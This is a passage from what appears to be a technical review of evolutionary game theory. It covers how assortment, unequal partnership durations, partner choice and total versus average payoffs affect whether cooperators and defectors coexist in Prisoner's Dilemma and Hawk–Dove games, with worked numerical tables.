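When defectors are very rare, a defector meets another with probability α and earns αP + (1 − α)T, while cooperators earn R. Defectors cannot invade if

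α > (T − R)/(T − P).

To see which threshold is higher, write R − S as (P − S) + (R − P) and T − P as (T − R) + (R − P). Each threshold is then the gain from defecting, divided by that gain plus R − P. The gain is P − S against a defector and T − R against a cooperator, and the larger gain gives the higher threshold. There are three cases:

- **T + S > R + P:** defecting gains more against a cooperator. Values of α between the thresholds let cooperators invade defectors and defectors invade cooperators, so the two coexist.
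- **T + S < R + P:** defecting gains more against a defector. Between the thresholds neither type can invade the other, so both ends are stable and an invasion barrier separates them.
- **T + S = R + P:** the thresholds coincide, as in the donation game.

With the standard payoffs, cooperators invade when α exceeds 1/3 and take over when it reaches 1/2. Between these values the stable share of cooperators is

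x = (3α − 1)/(1 − α).

| α | Stable share of cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| 0.45 | 0.64 | 2.4 |
| 0.50 or more | 1 | 3 |

At α = 0.4 the population settles at one cooperator for every two defectors. Cooperators then meet cooperators 60% of the time, defectors meet them 20% of the time, and both earn 1.8. Cooperators earn more than defectors when they are rarer than this and less when they are more common, so the population reaches this mix from any mixed start, even one with a single cooperator in a million. Marshall illustrates coexistence with α = 5/12, which gives three cooperators for every four defectors.

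The range of α that allows coexistence is narrow, and small differences in how siblings are related or whom they copy can move a population across it. Full siblings who always copy a parent have α = 1/2, just enough for cooperation to take over. With half siblings, α is 1/4 and everyone defects. If full siblings each copy a stranger instead of a parent one time in ten, α is 0.405 and about 36% of the population cooperates.

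Marshall's example of the opposite case has payoffs of T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 0. Cooperators can invade only if α exceeds 0.4, but once common they resist defectors if α exceeds 0.25. At α = 1/3 the barrier is at x = 1/2, so whichever type starts in the majority takes over.

We can also fold the assortment into the payoffs and treat encounters as random, as *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) does in its study of competition within and between groups. Pairs of the same type keep their payoffs. A cooperator facing a defector now gets αR + (1 − α)S, and a defector facing a cooperator gets αP + (1 − α)T. For the standard payoffs and α = 0.4, this gives:

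| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1.2 |
| **Defect** | 3.4 | 1 |

Each strategy is now the better reply to the other, so this is a snowdrift game. Marshall's second set of payoffs becomes a stag hunt at α = 1/3. This kind of assortment therefore turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game that allows cooperation even under random mixing.

### Help received and help given

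Hamilton's rule assumes that costs and benefits add up. With the standard payoffs they don't, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. If we take the cost as P − S = 1 and the benefit as T − P = 4, the rule gives a threshold of α = 1/4 for cooperation to spread. The actual threshold is 1/3 when cooperators are rare and rises to 1/2 as they become common.

John Maynard Smith proposed a way to extend the rule to such games. Give each player its own payoff plus r times its relative's payoff, and look for the stable strategies of the resulting game. This total is the player's inclusive fitness. *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (2014) credits Hamilton with hinting at this payoff table in 1971. With the standard payoffs and r = 0.4 it is:

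| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 | 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| **Defect** | 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 5 | 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 |

This is also a snowdrift game, but its stable mixture has 3/7 cooperators instead of 1/3. Cooperators and defectors coexist when r is between 1/4 and 2/3, a much wider range than the one from 1/3 to 1/2.

Grafen objected that the table includes the relative's payoff but leaves out the relative's likely behavior. Its mixture is calculated as if a cooperator and a defector were equally likely to have a cooperating partner, when relatives in fact tend to play the same strategy. He counted only an individual's own payoff and put kinship into the encounters, which gives the averages used above. As Bergstrom recounts, Maynard Smith and W. G. S. Hines accepted the objection and called Grafen's measure personal fitness. If π(x, y) is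 the payoff from playing x against y, the two measures are

inclusive fitness: π(x, y) + rπ(y, x)

personal fitness: rπ(x, x) + (1 − r)π(x, y).

According to Bergstrom, inclusive fitness counts the help an individual gives to relatives, while personal fitness counts the help it receives from them. Both lead to rb > c in the donation game, because a cooperator's cost and the benefit it gives don't depend on what the partner does. *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2023) still uses the inclusive table to make repeated games easier to analyze, while noting that Grafen showed the table can give wrong results.

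### Individuals who sometimes cooperate

Suppose now that a gene sets the probability of cooperating, instead of making its carrier always cooperate or always defect, and that relatives who share the gene choose independently. Grafen found that the inclusive table then "amazingly happens to give the correct answer" (quoted in Bergstrom). With the standard payoffs and α = 0.4, every individual in the stable population cooperates with probability 3/7.

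This is a problem for the stable mixture of pure cooperators and pure defectors, in which both types earn 1.8. A rare newcomer who cooperates half the time meets its own kind with probability 0.4. It earns 2.25 on average in those encounters and about 1.67 in the others, or 1.9 overall, so it can invade. Its advantage arises because two of these newcomers choose independently, so sometimes one cooperates and the other defects. Such a pair earns 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, whereas pairs that match earn 3 or 1 each, an average of 2. Within the band, the mixture of pure types is therefore stable only if individuals cannot randomize.

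The result also depends on whether partners share genes or behave alike in the encounter itself. Toro and Silió, in *Assortment of encounters in the two-strategy game* (1986), find that if encounters bring together individuals who behave alike, a mixture of pure types and a population of randomizers have the same solution. An individual that cooperates on a given occasion then has the same chance of meeting a cooperating partner whether it always cooperates or only sometimes does. With the standard payoffs and α = 0.4, a third of all acts are cooperative either way. The difference between 1/3 and 3/7 arises only when relatives share the tendency to cooperate but not the outcome of each choice.

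The inclusive table is also right when the two players have different roles and separate genes control behavior in each. Bergstrom's example is an older and a younger sibling. The table assumes that the partner's behavior is independent of the gene, and this holds for a mutant gene that changes only how older siblings behave, even if the younger sibling carries it. If one gene controls behavior in both roles, a version of personal fitness applies instead.

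With the standard payoffs and r = 0.4, the table shows that the better reply is the opposite of the other player's move. If separate genes control behavior in each role, one role therefore ends up cooperating and the other defecting. Marshall studies such roles in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players who made different choices in the last round use different genes to choose their next move. For intermediate degrees of relatedness, selection tends to make players in one role always cooperate and those in the other always defect. Both behaviors persist even though everyone carries the same genes, because a player's role determines its behavior.

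### When preferences evolve

Because people choose what to do, evolution may act on their preferences instead of their strategies. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull 2013) models this case with individuals whose partners cannot observe their preferences. Each individual plays the strategy that best satisfies its own preferences, given the mix of types in the population. Preferences spread if the behavior they lead to earns high payoffs, regardless of how much satisfaction it brings.

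Alger and Weibull find that evolution favors a mixture of self-interest and a form of morality. An individual with such preferences, whom they call *homo moralis*, chooses x to maximize

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first term is a person's own payoff against a partner who plays y. The second is what that person would earn if the partner acted the same way, and κ is the weight on this moral consideration. A purely selfish person has κ = 0. The formula is the same as the one for personal fitness, with κ in place of r. The main result is that evolution favors a κ equal to the index of assortativity when newcomers are rare, which is 1/2 for siblings. A population with this κ resists rare types that behave differently, as long as its members have a single best reply to the strategies they play. Types that settle on some other behavior can be invaded.

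In an earlier version, Alger and Weibull (2012) apply this to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with T − R greater than P − S, allowing players to randomize. *Homo moralis* defects if κ is at most (P − S)/(T − P), cooperates if it is at least (T − R)/(R − S), and randomizes in between. For the standard payoffs the limits are 1/4 and 2/3, as in the inclusive table. When α is 0.4, evolution therefore leads to a population in which everyone has the same preferences and cooperates with probability 3/7, so cooperation and defection coexist without separate types of cooperators and defectors.

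Selfish preferences lose out when α is positive and the moral term makes *homo moralis* behave differently from a selfish person. At α = 0, selfish preferences are stable. At α = 0.2, *homo moralis* with κ = 0.2 defects just as a selfish person does, so selection cannot favor one over the other.

These models all take α as given. Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, let α evolve together with cooperation and find that in most cases it ends at either zero or one. With the standard payoffs, everyone defects at zero and cooperates at one. A lasting value between 1/3 and 1/2 would need a cause outside the game, such as the inheritance rules that set α for siblings.

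## Cooperating pairs that stay together longer

Suppose that new pairs form at random, but two cooperators stay together longer than other pairs do. At any moment, more cooperators then have a cooperating partner than chance alone would produce. Křivan and Cressman (2017) analyze this idea in *Interaction times change evolutionary outcomes*. Their threshold for coexistence matches Taylor and Nowak's, but the population settles at a different mixture of cooperators and defectors.

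### How the pairs settle

Everyone always has one partner. Two cooperators stay together for an average time τ_CC, a mixed pair for τ_CD and two defectors for τ_DD. When a pair breaks up, both members immediately find new partners at random among the others who have just become free.

Let n_CC, n_CD and n_DD be the numbers of pairs of each kind. Pairs break up at a constant rate, so n_CC/τ_CC pairs of cooperators break up per unit of time, and likewise for the other kinds. This frees

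s_C = 2n_CC/τ_CC + n_CD/τ_CD cooperators and

s_D = 2n_DD/τ_DD + n_CD/τ_CD defectors.

These players form (s_C + s_D)/2 new pairs, of which a share [s_C/(s_C + s_D)]² consists of two cooperators. The number of cooperating pairs therefore changes at the rate

dn_CC/dt = −n_CC/τ_CC + s_C²/[2(s_C + s_D)],

and similar equations hold for the other pairs. The numbers settle when as many pairs of each kind form as break up. New pairs form at random, so at that point the pairs breaking up must also be in the proportions of random pairing. Geneticists call these Hardy–Weinberg proportions: with random mating, two gene variants with shares x and 1 − x produce the three genotypes in shares x², 2x(1 − x) and (1 − x)². The product of the first and last is a quarter of the square of the middle one, so

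(n_CC/τ_CC) × (n_DD/τ_DD) = ¼ (n_CD/τ_CD)².

Moving the durations to one side gives

4n_CC·n_DD/n_CD² = τ_CC·τ_DD/τ_CD².

The right-hand side is the like-with-like ratio K, with durations in place of meeting rates.

For example, take 160 individuals, half of them cooperators. Cooperating pairs last nine rounds on average and other pairs last one, so K = 9.

| | All pairs last equally long | Cooperating pairs last nine times as long |
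|---|---|---|
| Pairs of cooperators | 20 | 30 |
| Mixed pairs | 40 | 20 |
| Pairs of defectors | 20 | 30 |

When cooperating pairs last longer, about 27 cooperators and 80 defectors become free each round. A new partner is therefore a cooperator only a quarter of the time, although half the population cooperates. The odds are the same for both types, but a cooperator keeps a cooperating partner for nine rounds and a defector for one. At any moment, 75% of cooperators and 25% of defectors have a cooperating partner. Defectors suffer because most cooperators are in lasting pairs and rarely become free.

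### The same threshold, a different mixture

The odds that a cooperator's partner cooperates, p/(1 − p), are 2n_CC/n_CD. The same odds for a defector, q/(1 − q), are n_CD/(2n_DD). Dividing one by the other gives

[p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)] = K.

Taylor and Nowak's formulas for p and q satisfy the same equation. If a pair collects its payoffs in every round, the two types' average payoffs depend only on p and q, so the threshold must also be the same, K > ρ².

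The two models differ in the share of cooperators that goes with each p and q. Pair balance, x(1 − p) = (1 − x)q, holds when everyone has exactly one partner but fails when meeting rates are unequal. The table compares the models for b = 3, c = 1 and K = 9, with meeting rates r_CC = r_DD = 3.

| | Barrier | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, p | 0.40 | 0.93 |
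| Chance that a defector's partner cooperates, q | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Average payoff of both types | 0.21 | 1.79 |
| Share of cooperators, unequal meeting rates | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Share of cooperators, unequal durations | 0.105 | 0.895 |

The last two rows describe the same encounters. In the meeting-rate model, cooperators at the mixture have more encounters each than defectors, so they are 82% of the population but 89.5% of the participants in encounters. When everyone always has one partner, the two percentages are the same.

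Křivan and Cressman solve for the equilibria exactly. In terms of K, they are

x = ½[1 ± √(1 − 4bc/((b − c)²(K − 1)))].

When pairs differ in how long they last, the outcome depends only on K. The result for K = 9 is the same whether cooperating pairs last nine times as long as the others, defecting pairs do, or both last three times as long as mixed pairs. With meeting rates, K = 9 gave very different mixtures depending on which like pairs met more often. The standard payoffs and K = 9 give a barrier at 0.13 and a mixture at 0.72, compared with 0.21 and 0.66 for equal like-with-like meeting rates. As in the meeting-rate model, rare cooperators cannot invade.

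In *Two-strategy games with time constraints on regular graphs*, Broom and Křivan (2020) describe unequal meeting rates as the practical consequence of unequal interaction times. They also point out that Taylor and Nowak average over encounters without tracking the pairs.

### Two ways to average, and only one threshold

Křivan and Cressman propose two definitions of fitness, which give different thresholds. One is the expected payoff per unit of time, calculated by dividing the payoff from each partnership by its duration and averaging over the partners that individuals of a given type have at any moment. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one round per unit of time, this is the average payoff per round, pb − c for cooperators and qb for defectors. This definition gives the earlier donation-game threshold, K > ((b + c)/(b − c))².

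The other definition is the expected payoff per expected time, an approach familiar from studies of foraging animals. It averages the payoffs and the durations separately and then divides. For a cooperator this gives

(2n_CC·π_CC + n_CD·π_CD) / (2n_CC·τ_CC + n_CD·τ_CD),

where π_CC and π_CD are the payoffs from a whole partnership. Coexistence then requires only K > (b + c)/(b − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, the thresholds are 9 and 3. If only cooperating pairs last longer than one round, they must therefore last more than nine rounds under one definition and more than three under the other. Křivan and Cressman take the lower threshold as a sign that cooperation evolves more easily when fitness works this way.

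*Revisiting the "fallacy of averages" in ecology* (Broom, Cressman and Křivan, 2019) shows that the two definitions agree if the averages use the right weights. Payoffs per round must be weighted by the share of time spent in each kind of partnership, and payoffs per partnership by the share of partnerships of each kind. These shares differ because a long partnership is more likely to be under way at any given moment. Weighting payoffs per partnership by shares of time is a mistake that Broom and colleagues call length-biased sampling. The 2017 formula makes this mistake, because n_CC and n_CD count the pairs that exist at one moment.

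In the population of 160, with b = 2 and c = 1, a cooperator spends 75% of its rounds with cooperators, although only 25% of its partnerships are with them.

| How a cooperator's payoff is averaged | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per round, by share of time | 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Per partnership, by share of partnerships | (0.25 × 9 − 0.75 × 1)/(0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1) | 0.5 |
| Per partnership, by share of time | (0.75 × 9 − 0.25 × 1)/(0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1) | 0.93 |

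Defectors earn 0.5, so the two types do equally well, as they should at the threshold of K = 9. The last row counts the length of a partnership twice, which makes cooperators look almost twice as successful as they are. Counting it twice replaces K with K² in the equation for the odds, so the threshold for K becomes (b + c)/(b − c) instead of its square. Broom and colleagues rework the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the correct weights and obtain only the squared threshold.

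The opposite mistake, weighting a payoff per unit of time by the share of events, was part of a dispute among ecologists in the early 1980s. Suppose a forager spends three minutes in an empty patch and then five minutes in a patch where it finds six units of food. It gains 0.75 units per minute. The unweighted average of the rates in the two patches, 0 and 1.2, is 0.6.

### Leaving defectors

Křivan and Cressman's main application is a game in which players may leave their partners. Both cooperators and defectors earn more with a cooperator, so it makes sense for everyone to leave a defector and stay with a cooperator. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2016) models this rule and tests the option to leave in an experiment with students. Under this rule, mixed pairs and pairs of defectors break up after one round. Pairs of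 cooperators separate only by chance, with a fixed probability after each round.

K is then the average number of rounds that two cooperators stay together. With b = 3 and c = 1, K must exceed 4, so the probability of separation must be below 1/4. If that probability is 1/6, the stable mixture has 82% cooperators. If it is 1/100, the mixture has 99% cooperators and the barrier is below 1%.

The model also works with other rules for leaving a partner. Křivan and Cressman (2020) compare such rules in *Defectors’ intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, where players either contribute to a common pool or keep their money. With two players and a pool that grows by less than a factor of two, this is a donation game. The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and an average of six rounds for pairs that nobody chooses to leave.

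| Rule | Rounds: two cooperators | Rounds: mixed pair | Rounds: two defectors | K | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave defectors | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.82 |
| Leave cooperators | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.82 |
| Leave anyone of the other type | 6 | 1 | 6 | 36 | 0.98 |
| Leave anyone of your own type | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1/36 | 0 |
| Never leave | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Leaving cooperators works as well as leaving defectors because it keeps defectors paired with each other for longer, so they cannot exploit anyone. But leaving cooperators makes little sense for a player who wants a high payoff, and people in experiments seldom do it. The best rule splits only mixed pairs. Cooperating pairs then need to last more than (b + c)/(b − c) rounds, or 2 in this example, instead of 4.

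Mixed pairs also split if cooperators never leave and defectors refuse to stay with cooperators. Křivan and Cressman use numerical calculations to extend the comparison to larger groups, mainly of four. They again find that cooperation does best if only groups made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors stay together.

### Is this still a one-shot game?

Pairs in these models play many rounds, but each individual always cooperates or always defects, whatever its partner does. Each round has the payoffs of the one-shot game, so the advantage of defecting in any one round is the same. Coexistence comes entirely from the difference in how long pairs last. If all pairs last equally long, K is 1 and defectors take over, however many rounds each pair plays.

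The opting-out game is still a repeated game in one important respect, because players leave in response to what their partner did. At the stable mixture with b = 3, c = 1 and cooperating pairs that last six rounds on average, a player whose partner has already cooperated can expect another six rounds at 2 each, or 12 in total, if both keep cooperating. If the player defects, it earns 3 once, loses the partner and then earns the general average of about 1.63 per round, which totals about 11.2 over the same six rounds. A self-interested player would therefore cooperate with a proven cooperator, which never happens in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

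The results for cooperating pairs also require a payoff in every round. Suppose instead that two cooperators collect b − c only once, however long they stay together, while other pairs last one unit of time. By the equation for the odds, p is at most τ_CC times q, so cooperators earn at most q(b − c) per unit of time. Defectors earn qb, which is more, however long cooperating pairs last.

Long pairs of defectors can protect cooperators even if each pair plays only once. Křivan and Cressman's 2017 paper applies the model to the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource worth 2V. Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight, so that each gets V − C on average after the cost of fighting. If C is less than V, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 2V, R = V, P = V − C and S = 0, and playing Dove is cooperation. Hawks take over if all contests last equally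 long. But if fights between Hawks last more than

3 − C/V + 2√(1 − C/V)

times as long as other contests, there is also a stable mixture of Hawks and Doves. With V = 2 and C = 1, the factor is about 3.9. If fights last ten times as long as other contests, the mixture has about 78% Doves, and Doves can reach it from a starting share of about 0.7%. Long fights keep Hawks away from Doves and also reduce what Hawks earn per hour. No animal responds to what its opponent did before, and no pair collects twice, so the one-shot game remains intact.

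Delays can also hurt a strategy. In *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (2021), each strategy has its own delay, and in games with a stable mixture of strategies, a longer delay makes a strategy rarer in that mixture. Whether a long interaction helps those involved therefore depends on what they earn while it lasts.

### Pairs among neighbors

Broom and Křivan place the model on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbors and plays with one of them at a time. Two free neighbors meet at a constant rate, so individuals now spend some time alone. Each individual cooperates with some probability, and the question is whether a mutant with a slightly different probability spreads. Under birth–death updating, an individual reproduces with a probability that increases with its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbor. Under death–birth updating,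 a random individual dies and its neighbors compete to fill the empty place.

With b = 2 and c = 1, universal defection is stable under both birth–death and death–birth updating, and a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors appears once cooperating pairs last long enough. With fewer neighbors, pairs don't need to last as long, and the mixture contains more cooperators. This effect is much larger under death–birth updating. Broom and Křivan attribute the difference to who plays whom. Under birth–death updating, a parent also plays the neighbor it replaces, and this single contact has a large effect however many neighbors there are. Under death–birth updating, neighbors competing for an empty place do not play each other. With many neighbors, the results under both rules approach those of the 2017 model.

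In the Hawk–Dove game, the effect of having fewer neighbors depends on the updating rule. Under birth–death updating with V = 2 and C = 1, Hawks and Doves first coexist when fights last about 4.5 times as long as other contests if everyone has fifty neighbors, but about 5.6 times as long if everyone has four. Under death–birth updating, fewer neighbors make it easier for Doves to survive. These calculations assume a very large network in which an individual's neighbors are rarely neighbors of each other, so they may not apply to close-knit groups.

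### Extending the choices

Zhang and colleagues argue that players who tolerate defectors cannot invade the stable mixture, because both cooperators and defectors spend less time with cooperators if they stay with defectors than if they leave. This argument applies only to players whose moves are fixed. Křivan and Cressman warn in a 2020 paper that the mixture may no longer be stable, or even an equilibrium, if players can also choose their moves based on what happened earlier.

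*Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) allows such conditional moves and finds that populations alternate between cooperative equilibria and complete defection, instead of settling into the stable mixture of the opting-out model. They alternate because mutations that make no immediate difference to payoffs open the way for others that do. The option to leave makes defecting less effective as a punishment, since the punished partner can go. It still increases cooperation overall, partly because populations escape from universal defection sooner.

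Two papers replace fixed types with individuals who adjust their behavior. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) studies learning agents under several rules for staying with a partner, including staying only if both cooperate and only if both defect. Those two rules give the same K when types are fixed. In Russell, Nugent and Bara's *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026), individuals can cooperate to any degree and move towards the behavior of more successful neighbors. Links between cooperative individuals strengthen. Without random changes in behavior, everyone ends up cooperating to the same degree, so distinct cooperators and defectors do not persist.

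*The asymmetric Hawk-Dove game with costs measured as time lost* (Křivan and Cressman, 2022) adds a recovery period after fights, which may differ for winners and losers. The numbers of pairs divided by their durations still satisfy the same relation, although some individuals are now alone. Depending on the times, Hawks take over, the two types coexist, or each type is stable once it is common. In time-constrained games with only two strategies, an evolutionarily stable mixture is also stable under the replicator equation. *Dynamically Unstable ESS in Matrix Games Under Time Constraints* (Varga and Garay, 2024) shows that this does not hold in general, so the two-strategy results may not carry over to populations with more strategies.

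## Payoffs added up over unequal numbers of partners

When everyone always has exactly one partner, a player's total payoff per round equals its average payoff per partner. The two can differ when players have several partners at once and some have more than others. A cooperator who averages 1 per partner with ten partners earns 10 in total, while a defector who averages 2 per partner with four partners earns 8. If totals determine which type spreads, the stable mixture usually disappears, and cooperators either die out or take over completely.

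### Links that form and break

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, study totals in a model they call active linking. Any two individuals may or may not have a link, and linked individuals play the game with each other. Cooperators seek new links with propensity λ_C and defectors with propensity λ_D. A missing link between an individual of type i and one of type j forms at rate λ_iλ_j, and an existing link lasts for an average time τ_ij. If N_ij links of this kind are possible and X_ij exist, then

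dX_ij/dt = λ_iλ_j(N_ij − X_ij) − X_ij/τ_ij.

The first term counts the links that form and the second those that break. The number of links settles when the two are equal. The fraction of possible links that exist is then

φ_ij = λ_iλ_jτ_ij/(1 + λ_iλ_jτ_ij).

If links are rare, φ_ij is close to λ_iλ_jτ_ij. The propensities then cancel from the like-with-like ratio φ_CC·φ_DD/φ_CD², which leaves τ_CC·τ_DD/τ_CD², the same ratio of durations as in Křivan and Cressman's model. If individuals form links very readily, nearly every possible link exists, all three fractions approach 1, and the lifetimes stop mattering. This limit does not arise if the number of links is fixed and individuals only rewire them. *Moderate Intra-Group Bias Maximizes Cooperation on Interdependent Populations* uses such a model and divides each payoff by the probability that the link breaks, so a kind of link that breaks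 half as often counts twice as much.

### A new payoff table

Suppose that links change much faster than strategies. In a large population, a cooperator's total payoff is then proportional to xφ_CC·R + (1 − x)φ_CD·S, and a defector's to xφ_CD·T + (1 − x)φ_DD·P. These are the payoffs of a randomly mixing population that plays a different game:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
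| **Cooperate** | φ_CC·R | φ_CD·S |
| **Defect** | φ_CD·T | φ_DD·P |

As under random mixing, the order of the payoffs at the two ends determines the outcome. Cooperation is stable if φ_CC·R > φ_CD·T, and defection is stable if φ_DD·P > φ_CD·S. In the donation game defection is always stable, because P is zero and S is negative. Cooperation is also stable when

1 − φ_CD/φ_CC > c/b.

Pacheco and colleagues compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with the left-hand side in the place of relatedness. The barrier between the two stable ends is at

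x = φ_CD·c/[(φ_CC − φ_CD)(b − c)].

In the main example, b = 1, c = 0.5 and both types have a propensity of 0.4. Links between cooperators last 10 units of time, mixed links 1.25 and links between defectors about 3.1. The fractions φ_CC, φ_CD and φ_DD are about 0.62, 0.17 and 0.33. The left-hand side is 0.73, well above c/b = 0.5, and the barrier is at about 37% cooperators. In a population of 100 that starts with 50 cooperators, cooperators almost always take over.

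A link's lifetime could also depend on its value to the pair. If lifetimes are proportional to the pair's average payoff in the donation game, mixed links last half as long as links between cooperators, and links between defectors break at once. The left-hand side becomes 1/(2 + θ), where θ = λ²τ_CC and λ is the propensity that both types share. Cooperation is therefore stable only if the benefit is more than 2 + θ times the cost. Forming links more readily raises this threshold, because individuals then replace broken links to defectors sooner.

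Pacheco, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Repeated games and direct reciprocity under active linking*, explain why payoffs add up. Each player plays with all its linked partners at the same time, so its payoff per unit of time is the sum over its links. This calculation requires rounds to be much shorter than links, and links to be much shorter than the time between changes of strategy. They also consider cooperators who stop cooperating with a partner that defects. A defector can then exploit each link only once, so longer links between cooperators and defectors help cooperators by leaving defectors fewer new links to exploit. In the one-shot game, longer links of this kind help only defectors.

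### Two verdicts on the same rates

Take b = 3 and c = 1, with φ_CC, φ_CD and φ_DD in the proportions 3 : 1 : 3. Averaging gives the result derived earlier, a barrier at 0.18 and a stable mixture at 0.82. Adding the payoffs gives this table:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

This is a stag hunt with a barrier at x = 1/4. The next table compares the two counts at three shares of cooperators, with encounters given as relative numbers.

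| x | Encounters: cooperator | Encounters: defector | Average: cooperator | Average: defector | Total: cooperator | Total: defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.89 | 2.25 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

At x = 0.9 the few defectors earn more per encounter, but a cooperator has more than twice as many encounters and earns almost twice as much in total. Defectors can therefore invade a population of cooperators when payoffs are averaged but not when they are added up. At x = 0.2 defectors have more encounters, so their total is higher even though cooperators have the higher average.

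Totals and averages give even more different results in Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak's example. Its like-with-like ratio is about 7.4, but when the benefit is twice the cost, cooperators need a ratio above 9 to beat defectors on average payoff. Defectors would therefore take over from any mixed start under averages, whereas under totals cooperators take over if they start above 37% of the population.

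Cooperators and defectors coexist under totals only if each type does better when rare, which requires

φ_CD·T > φ_CC·R and φ_CD·S > φ_DD·P.

The second condition fails at all meeting rates in the donation game, and also for the standard payoffs, where S is zero. If all four payoffs are positive, the condition requires φ_DD/φ_CD to be below S/P, which is less than 1, so defectors must meet each other less often than they meet cooperators. When payoffs are averaged instead of added, more frequent meetings among defectors help cooperators.

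For example, let T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, and let the meeting rates for CC, CD and DD pairs be in the proportions 1 : 1 : 0.4. Active linking produces such rates if two defectors soon drop each other while all other links last. Cooperators earn 4x + (1 − x) in total and defectors earn 5x + 0.8(1 − x). These totals are equal at x = 1/6, where the mixture is stable. Cooperators there have twice as many encounters as defectors and earn half as much from each. Defectors would take over at the same rates if payoffs were averaged per encounter.

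### What counts as zero

The payoffs 5, 4, 2 and 1 are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 2 in every case. Under random mixing or averaging, such a shift changes nothing. It matters for totals because individuals without a link earn zero, so adding 2 to every payoff pays everyone 2 for each encounter, and the type with more encounters gains more. With the rates 3, 1 and 3 again:

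| Added to every payoff | T, R, P, S | Outcome under totals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5, 4, 2, 1 | two stable ends, barrier at 0.42 |
| 0 | 3, 2, 0, −1 | two stable ends, barrier at 0.25 |
| −1 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | cooperators take over from any start |
| −2 | 1, 0, −2, −3 | stable mixture at 0.75 |

All four rows are Prisoner's Dilemmas with the same differences between payoffs, and averaging gives the same barrier and mixture for each. The negative shifts can represent the payoff a player loses by maintaining a link. If every link takes away 1, defectors in a population of defectors lose payoff on many links that bring them nothing, while a rare cooperator has fewer links to maintain. Cooperators can then invade. The last row is an exception to the rule that defectors must meet each other less. When mutual defection is harmful, meeting other defectors more often hurts defectors and helps cooperators.

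Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, prove the corresponding result for networks in which individuals have different numbers of neighbors. If each payoff changes from π to aπ + k, the total payoff of a player with n neighbors changes from Π to aΠ + kn. The term kn differs between neighbors with different n, so it affects who copies whom.

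They also simulated the effect on networks of 4,900 individuals with four neighbors on average. With the original payoffs of the Hawk–Dove game, scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many neighbors, appeared especially good for cooperation. Shifting the payoffs by 1 in either direction changed the level of cooperation on these networks considerably. After a shift of −1, they had less cooperation than a regular grid, and after a shift of +1, they had hardly more than random networks.

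To avoid this problem, Luthi and colleagues propose a third method. They subtract from each payoff the minimum that a player can guarantee itself by playing safe, then add up the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is P, which a defector gets even if the partner also defects. The subtraction removes any constant added to the payoffs, but players with more neighbors can still earn more. In simulations on scale-free networks, this method produced more cooperation than averaging payoffs but somewhat less than using raw totals.

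In active linking, the third count always sets the payoff for mutual defection to zero. A cooperator who meets a defector then gets S − P, which is negative in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so defection is stable and coexistence is impossible at any rates. With the standard payoffs and rates 3, 1 and 3, the barrier is at 1/3, compared with 3/7 for raw totals. Coexistence under totals therefore requires a nonzero payoff for mutual defection.

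### Hubs and the number of encounters

If every individual has the same number of neighbors, the total payoff is the average times a constant, so choosing one over the other changes only how strongly payoffs affect copying. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, show how much the choice can matter when the number of neighbors varies. Their simplest case is a star, in which one hub is linked to every other individual and the others are linked only to the hub. Individuals copy more successful neighbors, but payoffs affect copying only weakly. In a very large star, selection favors cooperation under total payoffs if the benefit is more than three times the cost, but never favors it under average payoffs, however large the benefit.

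A cooperating hub surrounded by cooperators has a very high total payoff, so its neighbors are likely to copy it. Averaging payoffs over partners removes that advantage. According to Maciejewski and colleagues, everyone plays the same game at different rates when payoffs are totaled, while individuals play different games depending on their position when payoffs are averaged. They take this as a reason to use totals when comparing networks.

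They also treat adding a constant to the payoffs as harmless under both counts, which conflicts with Luthi and colleagues' proof. The star result still holds because payoffs have only a weak effect there. A bonus for each encounter then favors whoever occupies the hub, whatever their strategy, and gives neither cooperators nor defectors an advantage over the other. This reasoning fails when the number of encounters depends on strategy, as it does in active linking.

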